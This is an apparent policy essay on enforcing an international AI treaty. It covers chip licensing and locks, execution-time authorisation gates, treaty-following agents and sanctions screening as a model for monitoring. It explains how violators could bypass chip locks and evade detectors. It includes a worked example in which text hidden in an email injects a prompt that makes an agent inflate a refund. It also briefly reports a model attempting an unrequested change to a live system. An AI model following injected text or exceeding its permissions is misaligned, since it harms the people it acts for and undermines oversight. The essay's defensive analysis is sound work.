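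In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, published in TIME in August, Perrigo (2026) reported on the small group of engineers working on verification technology. Amodo Design, one of the firms involved, is prototyping network taps and re-computation for Plan A. Its co-founder Thomas Milton discussed verification technology on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October. According to *Fides*, Amodo divided the engineering into 17 strands and graded four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. *Fides* is itself one of the few working pieces, a free software testbed for a tap that hashes inference traffic. Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way that a verifier can confirm, which would make it harder to hide a model on the chips.

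Engineers don't yet know whether splitters can work on the very fast links between chips inside a cluster, which matter most for training. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says this depends partly on whether the light needs amplifying after the split, and suggests starting with a demonstration on inference alone.

*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that verification tools are not ready to deploy. The engineers' own accounts support this. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably require states to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. The data centres could reopen later, once verification tools worked.

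## Locks on chips and permission checks on actions

Inspectors who discover a prohibited training run in a declared data centre need a way to stop it. An operator cheating under its government's orders will not switch off the chips on request, so a control must already be in place. Premise 4 in the case for gates is that violators cannot easily bypass such a control. Some designs lock the chip so that it does no work without a valid code. Others check a single action, such as a payment or an order for laboratory supplies, without shutting down the computer that proposed it.

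Most chip locks have been proposed but not built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates how close several of them are to being used, and the last column of the table is based mainly on those ratings.

| Gate | What it blocks | What it cannot tell apart | How near it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | All work on a chip once its allowance runs out | Training and inference, lawful or not | Needs research and development |
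| Guarantee processor | Computations that break a programmed rule | The same computation done for good and bad purposes | Several years of development |
| Limit on links between chips | Large clusters | AI training and large scientific simulations | Speculative inside chips, near-term for network equipment |
| Power cut-off | Everything at a site | Prohibited work and all other work there | Available at declared sites |
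| Code held by a rival state | All work on chips that need the code | Prohibited work and all other work on those chips | Needs research and development, politically speculative |

### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version. A licence is a small file that names one chip, gives it an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks of its internal clock) and carries a serial number and the regulator's digital signature. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, then does the following:

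1. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence in memory.
2. It checks that the signature is the regulator's, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

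The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can fetch the licence and load it. The regulator stops the chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since an owner who controls what reaches the chip could block any command to stop.

The length of the licence determines how much a violator can still do after the regulator finds out. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the licence lasts

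10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds,

or about six and a half days. The secret hall needs only 56 hours to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. If its chips had just loaded new licences, it could do the run more than twice over before they expired. One-day licences would leave it at most 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit.

Short licences are harder to run, however, because the chip has to record every licence it has used, or its owner could load the same file for ever. The safest record is a row of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If every licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses and a working life of five years needs licences of at least 18 days. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip issue a new request containing random data each time, for the regulator to sign. The chip then doesn't have to record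 used licences, but it stops working if the regulator's office goes offline.

Power failures cause a similar conflict. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so an honest operator would want spare licences. A dishonest operator could hoard them and keep working after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators grant a chip more licences only after it provides signed proof that it has used its old ones.

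Without hardware changes, the scheme remains open to physical attacks on the chip. Petrie expects these attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to satisfy for a loose limit than for a strict one, because exceeding a loose limit requires unlocking more chips. To finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a violator has to unlock about 64,000 H100s, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 64. If a skilled technician needed two days per chip, the larger job would take one person 350 years and the smaller one about four months.

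A mistake in the software is more dangerous because it can unlock every chip at once. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards, and within weeks it accidentally published a driver that lifted the restriction. Petrie thinks licensing is probably simpler to build than the mining restriction, since the chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing. But a chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware signed by its manufacturer, so a faulty release stays usable on every chip whose owner does not install the fix. Owners of hidden chips can also refuse the licensing update itself. Petrie proposes offering warranties and easier access to future exports only to owners who install the update, which would influence a cloud company but not a smuggler.

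In 2024 Petrie estimated that licence expiry could be ready in firmware within a year and in more secure hardware in two to four years. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed it as needing research and development. The delay may be due more to a lack of demand than to any technical obstacle, since even the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch.

Regulators could slow unlicensed chips instead of stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND scheme that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This would spare an honest owner a sudden halt, but it is too lenient to enforce a strict limit. At 1 per cent, the 10,000 chips in the secret hall would do the work of 100 and still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months.

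### Rules enforced inside the hardware

A licence of this kind treats all computing alike. The British research agency ARIA commissioned Petrie, Aarne and colleagues to design a lock that could distinguish a large training run from other work. In their design, a second, simpler computer called the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone opens it, sensors trigger a system that erases the secret keys inside and can also burn fuses to disable the chip permanently.

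The guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run and block the one that would take it past a threshold. It could require a licence only for very large runs, or require regular tests during training and stop the run if the model scored above an agreed level of ability. To keep the rules current, the chip would stop working unless its owner installed regular updates, for example every three months.

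When its licence lapsed, such a chip could fall back to a baseline instead of shutting down. The baseline could always permit small clusters, or a particular approved model with its safeguards in place. A hospital that relied on an approved model could then keep using it during a dispute between governments. However, nobody can reliably correct the baseline later, because an owner who benefits from a loophole has no reason to accept the fix.

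The design has limits that better engineering will not remove. Petrie and colleagues describe a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer could also build a large system out of several smaller networks, each below the threshold, and the chips running one network would have no simple way to detect the others. Petrie and colleagues expect divided systems to be less capable, so regulators could compensate by lowering the threshold.

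Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the mechanism into new chips, retrofitting it to finished ones, or changing only firmware or software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a lock for future chips that is harder to defeat. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which switches off a piece of essential circuitry unless it keeps receiving authorisation, so an attacker can't unlock the chip by defeating one component. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, only half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, new chips take years to design and years more to replace the old ones.

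Rivals who rely on a lock must also both be confident that it contains no hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device lock down whenever the two processors' outputs differ. They guess that this duplication might raise the cost of the security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Having one bloc build the processors for the other's chips would be riskier, because the builder could plant a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict its rival's computing.

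Production needs checking as well. Aarne and Petrie propose that testers examine a random one in 1,000 finished devices, partly by taking them apart. If n devices have been sabotaged, the chance that the testers pick at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that sampling catches at least one sabotaged device is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them and over 99.99 per cent if there are the 10,000 needed to fill the secret hall. If there is only one, the chance is 0.1 per cent, and one may be all a violator needs to copy a powerful model out of the protected system and run it on any chip. Sampling is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on training than at preventing a model from being copied. It also doesn't protect against tampering after devices leave the factory, which the enclosure is meant to address.

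Aarne and Petrie consider the enclosure the harder part to trust, because physical security is a less settled science than cryptography. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They say high physical security could take several years to achieve.

### Slower links and no power

Large training runs need chips that constantly exchange results, so governments could restrict the connections between chips instead of the chips themselves. A proposal that grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security would limit communication with chips outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips.

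If a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, a full exchange is 2,000 gigabytes, which takes about two seconds at full speed and 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. That delay would make ordinary training, which exchanges results every few seconds, impractical, but a method that exchanged them only a few times a day would barely slow down. The effect also depends on whether the rule limits each chip or the whole group, because 100 chips with 1 gigabyte per second each could share the work and finish in 20 seconds. A limit on links would therefore block today's usual way of training, but it would become less effective as developers improved the low-communication methods that already worry Koopmanschap and Barten.

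Cutting the power is cruder but needs no new technology. It has to happen inside the site, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running if the grid connection fails. At a declared site, inspectors can agree with the operator on a switch between the generators and the chips, and check that no cable bypasses it. The switch stops every customer's work along with the prohibited run. It also leaves the chips and the last saved copy of the model intact, so guards have to keep the operator from moving them or turning the power back on.

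### Codes held by the rival

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each switch off the other's new data centres. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains that new American chips would keep working only while China sent them a code, and new Chinese chips only while the United States did. In case someone got around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then seize them without firing missiles at the other's home territory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the codes may not be ready in time, and cruder switches would probably be used until they are.

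The switches have to work fast because Plan A allows computing capacity to grow while holding capability down, so if the deal collapsed, developers could use all the accumulated chips at once. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's own figures. In this calculation, capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

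By those figures, a code that lasted six and a half days, like Petrie's example licence, would still work after a burst in 2040 was over. Codes would have to expire within hours, but then a severed cable or a fault in Beijing could shut down data centres serving American hospitals. Forethought adds that a country preparing to break the deal might secretly disable the mechanism first, or copy its models elsewhere before the chips stopped.

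Forethought worries most that a country with the switch would not use it. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence would keep them from enforcing the deal under Plan A, because the accused country would switch off the accuser's data centres in return. By then, both economies might depend on those data centres for most of what they produce.

Kokotajlo accepts the high cost and regards it as useful, since governments would be tempted to use a switch that cost little to use in every trade dispute. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also grants that other countries might be "too chicken" to act if an American company had a plausible but unproven case that its superintelligence was safe. The trigger is also less clear than in the nuclear case. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that experts,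 who often disagree, would argue over whether AI research had taken a dangerous turn.

The rival's code might therefore fail to stop a violation even if it is impossible to bypass. The code works as a threat to end the whole arrangement. That threat is credible against an obvious attempt to build superintelligence but of little use against a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Holding an act until a separate check approves it

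A control that blocks only prohibited actions interferes less with legitimate ones. AI agents now send payments, order supplies and change machine settings, and each action has to pass through an interface before it takes effect. Under execution-time authorisation, that interface holds the action until a separate component has checked it and issued a permission for that action alone.

Two Internet-Drafts of September 2026 describe this under the name "execution finality". *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) sets out the procedure, and *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026) compares it with existing internet standards. Das submitted both as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes those standards and has not endorsed either draft. Das calls the idea patent-pending and asks IETF engineers to judge whether the gap it is meant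 to fill is real.

In one of Das's examples, a customer-service agent proposes a refund of 500. The fourth step below adds an attack to Das's example to show how a refusal happens.

1. **Request.** The agent asks the payment system to refund 500 to customer 18422. No money moves yet.
2. **Description.** Software records who is asking, which tool would act, the amount, the customer, the purpose and the version of the company's rules in force. It calculates a hash of this record.
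3. **First check.** A protected component confirms that the agent may issue refunds of this size and that the instruction came from the real support system. It issues a permission tied to the hash, valid once and only at the payment interface.
4. **Tampering.** Text hidden in a customer's email misleads the agent, which raises the amount to 5,000 before sending the order.
5. **Second check.** The payment interface calculates the hash of the order it has actually received. The hash does not match the permission.
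6. **Refusal.** The interface fails closed and does not send the money. The system records the refusal, and the agent has to make a new request for 5,000, which the first component judges afresh.

The second check protects against changes and reuse, but it does not improve the rules themselves. If the hidden text had misled the agent before the first step and the rules allowed refunds of 5,000, the refund would have passed both checks. Das also distrusts human approval as a substitute, arguing that a person who accepts 93 per cent of permission requests is no longer judging each action.

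Speed need not be an obstacle, because Das puts the slow work, such as an AI assessment of risk, before the act and leaves only quick comparisons for the moment of release. The companion draft suggests time budgets of 1 to 50 milliseconds for an agent's use of a software tool and less than 10 milliseconds for an industrial command, such as one that opens a circuit breaker on a power grid. Das presents these figures as illustrations, not measurements. Separating the two stages also confines the AI's errors to the first, when there is time to question them.

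The method could also apply to AI chips. Das describes holding a model's output in protected memory until it passes a check. Treaty inspectors might hold a newly trained model inside the data centre in the same way. The chips would already have done the prohibited training, but nobody could use the model elsewhere.

Das's strictest requirement is that no act can take effect without passing the gate, and it is also the hardest to meet outside a single company. A bank can route every refund through one interface that it controls, but no treaty body can do the same for every order of chips or laboratory equipment, because the buyer may find another seller.

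### Weapon codes and DNA orders

The permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, is an older example of a gate that blocks prohibited actions. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe, where foreign troops had close access to bombs that only the American president was supposed to release. Later versions accept a long code and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Designers placed the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief would need a long time to bypass it and might fail.

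The lock checks only whether someone with the authority to release the weapon has supplied the code, not whether the launch is justified. A chip licence works the same way. The weapon lock has advantages over a chip lock, because there were thousands of weapons compared with millions of chips, one government designed both the weapon and the lock, and the weapon had no everyday use that a wrong refusal would interrupt.

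Even so, military commanders sometimes resented the locks because they feared that a missing code would stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile crew officer, said that the Air Force for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for the locks had effectively disabled them, and bypassing them took no technical skill.

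Companies that make DNA to order use a different kind of check, which requires them to judge the requested action. A customer submits a genetic sequence, and software compares it with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a biologist examines the order and asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company then makes the DNA or refuses. This is the nearest working equivalent of a permission check on a laboratory order.

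It also has the weakness that Das's requirement predicts. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen, estimates that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A customer they refuse can look for a supplier outside the consortium. Screening software also has to keep up with new ways of designing proteins. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening programs missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. Updated programs caught most of them, but not all.

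A violator can defeat DNA screening by buying from a seller that doesn't screen or by disguising the order, whereas a weapon's lock stays with the weapon. A treaty that relied on permission checks would need to cover nearly all sellers and have someone keep testing the software against new disguises. Locks on chips need neither, but they provide no way to question the customer.

### Proofs that the software works

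All of these gates except the power switch depend on software, and anyone who found an error in that software could use it to open the gate. Testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out errors that would violate a property engineers have stated exactly. The engineers write a mathematical proof that the program has the property, and a computer checks every step.

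Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming assistants will make it cheaper to keep a lock's checking software up to date. These assistants could also help write proofs.

Gates should be easier to prove correct than most programs because their essential parts are small. A program that reads a licence with three fields and a signature is far simpler than an operating system. Engineers could try to prove that it never accepts the same licence twice, or that the meter never rises without a valid signature. If an AI wrote such a proof, rival governments would not have to trust the AI, because each could check the proof on its own computer. Aarne and Petrie list seL4 among the open projects that a trusted lock might build on.

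However, a proof covers only the property that the engineers stated. A gate proven never to crash can still enforce a badly written rule. A proof about software also assumes that the chip behaves as designed, and an attacker can break that assumption by altering the circuits. Formal verification therefore strengthens premise 4 where it was already strongest, but does little for the sealed enclosure, which Aarne and Petrie single out as poorly suited to formal proof.

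### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state could also build the refusal into the AI agent that acts for it. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments deploy agents that loyally carry out instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. Suppose an official tells such an agent to buy 10,000 chips for an undeclared hall. The agent checks the treaty, finds that the state must place any large set of chips in a declared facility, and declines.

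The designated text is called an AI-guiding treaty. Its parties would agree on the wording that their agents must follow and on the institutions around it. The proposal focuses on agents that governments use and on treaties about AI, although the method could also apply to arms exports or the laws of war. Some groundwork exists, such as Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI marketed as trained on data that includes international humanitarian law. But training a model on the law is much easier than ensuring that it will refuse an order that breaks the law.

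If an agent breached the treaty, its government might try to deny responsibility. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent this by treating the agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, under a modern reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It rejects legal personhood for the agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful, and suggests the scheme could work even if states left the question of responsibility open.

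The agent must also interpret the treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a term has its ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Lawyers applying that rule often disagree, and American and Chinese agents could differently interpret MIRI's ban on research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. Alternatively, the treaty could include special rules of interpretation and name a tribunal to settle disputes. That would make the agents more consistent, but they would still have to act before the tribunal had ruled on a new question.

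Proving compliance is a more serious difficulty. *Treaty-Following AI* presents the agents as a commitment that other states can verify, which could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. But those states would have to know which model a government was running and that nobody had retrained it, which requires the same access to data centres that inspectors struggle to get today. They would also have to know that the government had no other agents. A state that wanted to cheat could give the prohibited work to an ordinary model or a human official.

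Even an honest government's agents can miss a breach, because an agent can only refuse what it understands. An official may give each of ten agents a small part of a purchase without mentioning the hall. A new version of a model can also behave differently from the old one. Das reports that in one case a more capable model attempted a change to a live system that its predecessor had not, although both had the same tools, permissions and instructions. A treaty-following agent is therefore safer with an external gate behind it. The agent can recognise a breach that no fixed rule describes, and the gate will still stop an unlicensed order if the agent misreads the treaty.

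## Payment screening and the cost of blocking the wrong action

Banks already run an execution gate on a vast scale. Before sending money abroad, a bank uses software to compare the names in the payment with lists of sanctioned people, companies and ships, and it holds the payment if there is a likely match. Screening failures can bring fines of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of how well language models match sanctions records. Payment screening is therefore a good test of premise 3, that monitors can recognise prohibited actions in time and with tolerable error.

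### From match to release

The procedure below follows the Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), written by an association of large international banks.

1. **Match.** Software compares the sender, the recipient, the banks, any ships and the free-text notes in a payment with the lists. Because one name can have many spellings, the software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are.
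2. **Alert.** If the score passes a threshold that the bank has chosen, the software stops the payment and raises an alert.
3. **Review.** A trained analyst compares other details, such as the date of birth or the address, and dismisses the alert or passes it to a more senior investigator. Some banks require two people to approve each decision.
4. **Release or block.** The bank sends the payment, refuses it or freezes the money.

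The bank has to do all of this before it commits to moving the funds. An alert shows only that two pieces of text look alike. Some sanctions ban only certain activities by a company, and a name match does not show whether a payment is for one of them. Inspectors have the same difficulty with AI chips.

Nearly all payment screening alerts are false. While the European Union was preparing new rules on instant payments, payment firms reported that screening flagged between 0.4 and 9.4 per cent of cross-border instant payments. As many as 99.8 per cent of these alerts were wrong, which leaves two real matches in every 1,000 alerts. Each percentage point of rejections represented about 150,000 stopped payments.

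Most customers notice little of this. Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of payments on Swift, the main messaging network between banks, reach the recipient's bank within 10 minutes. About 80 per cent of the total time passes at that bank, which checks the payment and credits it to the account. Screening causes only part of the delay. Swift's *Spotlight on Speed 2025* (2025) ranks manual processes, including checks for financial crime, fourth among the causes, behind reporting requirements, currency controls and systems that do not run around the clock.

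Customers with lawful business in sanctioned countries fare much worse. In 2023, 32 per cent of payments to Syria arrived between three and ten months late, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Recommendations on strengthening national tri sector groups*. Most respondents to the survey in VOICE's *Adding to the evidence* (2021), which included 34 members of a European network of aid organisations, reported harm from sanctions and counter-terrorism rules, such as late or impossible transfers. Spencer and Alderson (2025) draw attention to local groups, particularly those led by women or with a Muslim background, in *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations*.

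Better software would solve only part of this problem. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* (2025) explains that banks delay or refuse aid payments because the rules are complex and ambiguous. A bank may know who the aid group is and still decline the payment because it cannot tell whether an exemption applies.

### What AI has changed

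Language models are much better than older software at telling similar names apart. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this using 689 names and addresses of organisations on the American sanctions lists. For each one, they prepared an exact copy, a plausible variant, a deceptively similar name or address, and an unrelated one. Large language models produced 92 per cent fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy-matching method and found 11 per cent more true matches.

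If the same reduction held for the alerts that European firms reported, 998 false alarms would fall to about 80, which is still 40 for each real match. The reduction may not hold, because half of the pairs in the experiment were true matches and all the organisations came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet. Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of individuals, which on the lists are often transliterated from Arabic, Russian or Chinese.

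*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested these harder names. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers, some of them sanctioned people with their names respelled in Turkish. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and three language models that a bank could run on its own computers then decided which to dismiss. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second review, compared with 24.4 for a rule that checked only dates of birth.

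But the models also dismissed 1.6 to 2.2 per cent of the sanctioned people the matching software had caught, while the simple rule dismissed none. The models at first passed Huyut's safety test, which allowed their miss rate to exceed the rule's by at most two percentage points. Huyut then found that 21 of the invented customers had faulty dates of birth, and none of the models passed when those customers were excluded.

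Each model failed differently. One treated small differences in dates as proof of a different person, although it was instructed not to. Another mistook names with reordered words or typing errors for different names. The third often analysed the case correctly but then dismissed the alert, so a supervisor who read only its reasoning would have missed the error.

The two studies used AI at different stages, which is why they seem to disagree about whether it catches more sanctioned parties. Allen and Hatfield's models replaced the matching software, so they could find names that the software missed. Huyut's models reviewed only the matches the software had already made, so they could wrongly dismiss a match but not add one. The largest losses in Huyut's test came from the earlier fuzzy matching, which recognised just 69 per cent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names. AI therefore looks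 more useful for raising alerts than for dismissing them. Huyut recommends leaving dates to a fixed rule and having people check a sample of the dismissals.

Using two models can also limit errors. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes this method for merging duplicate entries on sanctions lists. One model proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person settles any disagreement. This helps only when the two models make different mistakes.

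### How likely a breach must be before blocking

A gate that catches more breaches usually stops more lawful actions too, so its operator needs a rule for when to block. Let p be the probability that an action is a breach, L_f the loss from wrongly blocking a lawful action, and L_m the loss from missing a breach. Blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_f, and releasing has an expected loss of p × L_m. Blocking is better when

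p × L_m > (1 − p) × L_f, which means p > L_f ÷ (L_f + L_m).

If blocking a permitted action and missing a breach cause equal losses, the operator should block when a breach is more likely than not. If missing a breach causes 99 times the loss, the threshold for blocking falls to a 1 per cent chance of a breach.

Whether a bank should block a payment depends on whose losses count. Suppose a bank would earn €50 by sending an aid group's payment and would lose €5 million if the money reached a sanctioned person. Considering only its own losses, the bank should refuse whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 1 in 100,000. If refusing would cost the aid group and the people it serves €50,000, and the bank had to bear that loss too, the threshold would rise to about 1 per cent. The bank's caution makes sense given the penalties it faces, but other people bear most of the losses from its false alarms.

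The threshold could be far lower for a treaty on dangerous AI. Suppose that closing a lawful data centre for a week costs $10 million and that a missed breach would cost $10 trillion. The threshold is then one in a million. If one of 30,000 data centres contains a hidden prohibited project, the chance that it is in any given centre is 1 in 30,000 before any inspection, which is already 33 times the threshold. Under the rule, the operator would close all of them, at a cost of $300 billion, without evidence against any particular one.

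This is troubling even if the arithmetic is right. The decision depends almost entirely on L_m, which nobody can measure. An official who raises the estimate tenfold lowers the threshold tenfold. The owners of the closed data centres could not defend themselves with evidence, because the closure was not based on evidence about them.

The calculation also understates L_f. Governments that suffer repeated wrong closures may leave the agreement, which would make the catastrophe more likely. If each wrong closure raised the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one in a thousand, it would add $10 billion in expected losses, and the threshold would rise to about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who places a high value on preventing a breach should therefore also value keeping governments in the agreement.

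The operator can often also hold the action while somebody checks it. If a review costs C, including the delay, and always finds the truth, it is better than deciding at once when C is less than both the expected loss from allowing the action, p × L_m, and the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − p) × L_f. At $100,000 per visit, inspecting all 30,000 data centres would cost $3 billion, a hundredth of the cost of closing them. But when L_m is large, almost every action is worth reviewing, and inspectors soon run out of time.

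### One hidden facility among 30,000

Inspectors therefore need a detector to identify which sites to visit first. The upper estimate is that 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. In a hypothetical case, exactly one of them is in breach, and the detector has a 99 per cent chance of flagging it but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful sites.

The detector will probably flag the guilty site, but it will also flag about 300 of the 29,999 lawful ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

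0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 300) ≈ 0.3 per cent.

A detector that seems 99 per cent accurate is wrong about almost every site it flags, because breaches are so rare. The share of its flags that are correct is close to the 0.2 per cent of bank alerts that turn out to be real.

A second flag from an equally accurate detector multiplies the odds of guilt by 99 if the two detectors' errors are independent. About three lawful sites would then have two flags, and a site with two flags would have about a 25 per cent chance of being guilty. With three flags, the chance is about 97 per cent. Closing a site on one flag makes sense only if missing a guilty site does at least 300 times as much harm as closing a lawful one. With two flags, three times as much harm is enough.

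The table shows how much these figures depend on assuming that the detectors make independent errors and that the violator does nothing to evade them. Under those assumptions, a combination of energy, cargo and payment records looks very powerful.

| Flags on the same site | Independent errors | Errors with a common cause | Violator in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Two | 25% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
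| Three | 97% | 1.3% | 3% |

In the third column, the next detector also flags half of the lawful sites that one detector has flagged, instead of 1 per cent. In the last column, errors are independent, but the violator's disguise cuts each detector's chance of flagging the breach from 99 to 10 per cent.

The third column is probably closer to reality than the second. A company that opens a lawful data centre draws steady power, imports servers and pays a chip seller, so it may trigger all three detectors for the same innocent reason. Together the signals are strong evidence that the site is a data centre, but almost no evidence that it is doing anything prohibited. A clerical error can also trigger all three, because if a lawful site is left off the register, its electricity use, imports and payments will all look undeclared.

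Name and date of birth are a better pair of signals because an innocent person who shares a sanctioned person's name has no particular reason to share their date of birth. In Huyut's test, comparing dates of birth cut the number of innocent customers sent to second review from 135.5 to 24.4 per 1,000. Similarly, treaty monitors would gain more from a source with different weaknesses, such as a tip from an employee, than from a third record of the same purchase.

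### Violators who learn the detector

In the example, the disguise makes each flag weaker evidence and leaves only a one in 1,000 chance that all three detectors flag the guilty site. A rule that requires three flags before anyone acts would protect lawful sites well but almost never catch this violator. A violator could also set up harmless decoys that trigger the detectors and waste the inspectors' time.

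Many banks' screening systems miss sanctioned names when the details are slightly altered. FIN-FSA (2026), Finland's financial supervisor, tested the systems of 17 banks and payment firms. Most did well with names copied exactly from the sanctions lists, although four did poorly. The supervisor then made small changes to the data, such as removing or replacing a letter or changing a date of birth. Only seven firms still did well in screening customers, and only five in screening payments.

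Errors that are rare in a random test can become common once somebody looks for them. If a sanctioned person learned that a bank's model treats a birthday one day off as proof of a different person, they could deliberately make this mistake when applying for an account. The model would probably miss them, even if it missed only 2 per cent of cases on average. Tests of a treaty's detectors would have to include people who try repeatedly to get past them, as well as a random sample of ordinary cases.

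### When there is no time for a person to look

Instant payments in euros have to arrive within 10 seconds. The European Commission points out that firms can report suspected money laundering after a payment, but have to complete sanctions checks before it. No analyst can investigate an alert in 10 seconds, so firms rejected flagged payments by default, even though nearly all of them were lawful.

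The European Parliament and Council responded with *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), under which firms no longer check each instant euro payment against the EU's asset-freezing lists and instead check their own customers against those lists at least once a day. The change took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*. An analyst now has time to resolve a doubtful match before the customer tries to pay anyone.

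The new system depends on fast updates. A sanctioned person has the strongest reason to move money just after being listed, and FIN-FSA warns that even a 24-hour delay is risky. The regulation therefore also requires a check as soon as new sanctions take effect.

A treaty on AI could copy this approach by licensing data-centre operators and checking them regularly, without reviewing each job. It would work less well than it does for asset freezes, which apply to a person whatever the payment is for, so knowing the customer is enough. A licensed operator can still start a prohibited training run, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing.

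AI could instead make the review fast enough. In Allen and Hatfield's test, large models took about 0.45 seconds per comparison, and Huyut's models typically took between 1.4 and 9.4 seconds per alert. Either could fit within the 10-second limit. But comparing one payment with all 7,103 entries on Huyut's list would take 53 minutes at 0.45 seconds each. Allen and Hatfield therefore used fuzzy matching for the clear cases and sent only the doubtful ones to a language model, which cut the average time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

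The bank would then release or refuse many payments that no person had looked at. From July 2027, EU law on money laundering will require "meaningful human intervention" when firms use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. The customer will also be able to demand an explanation and challenge the decision. Huyut notes that when a model dismisses more alerts, people have less influence over the decisions that let a sanctioned person through.

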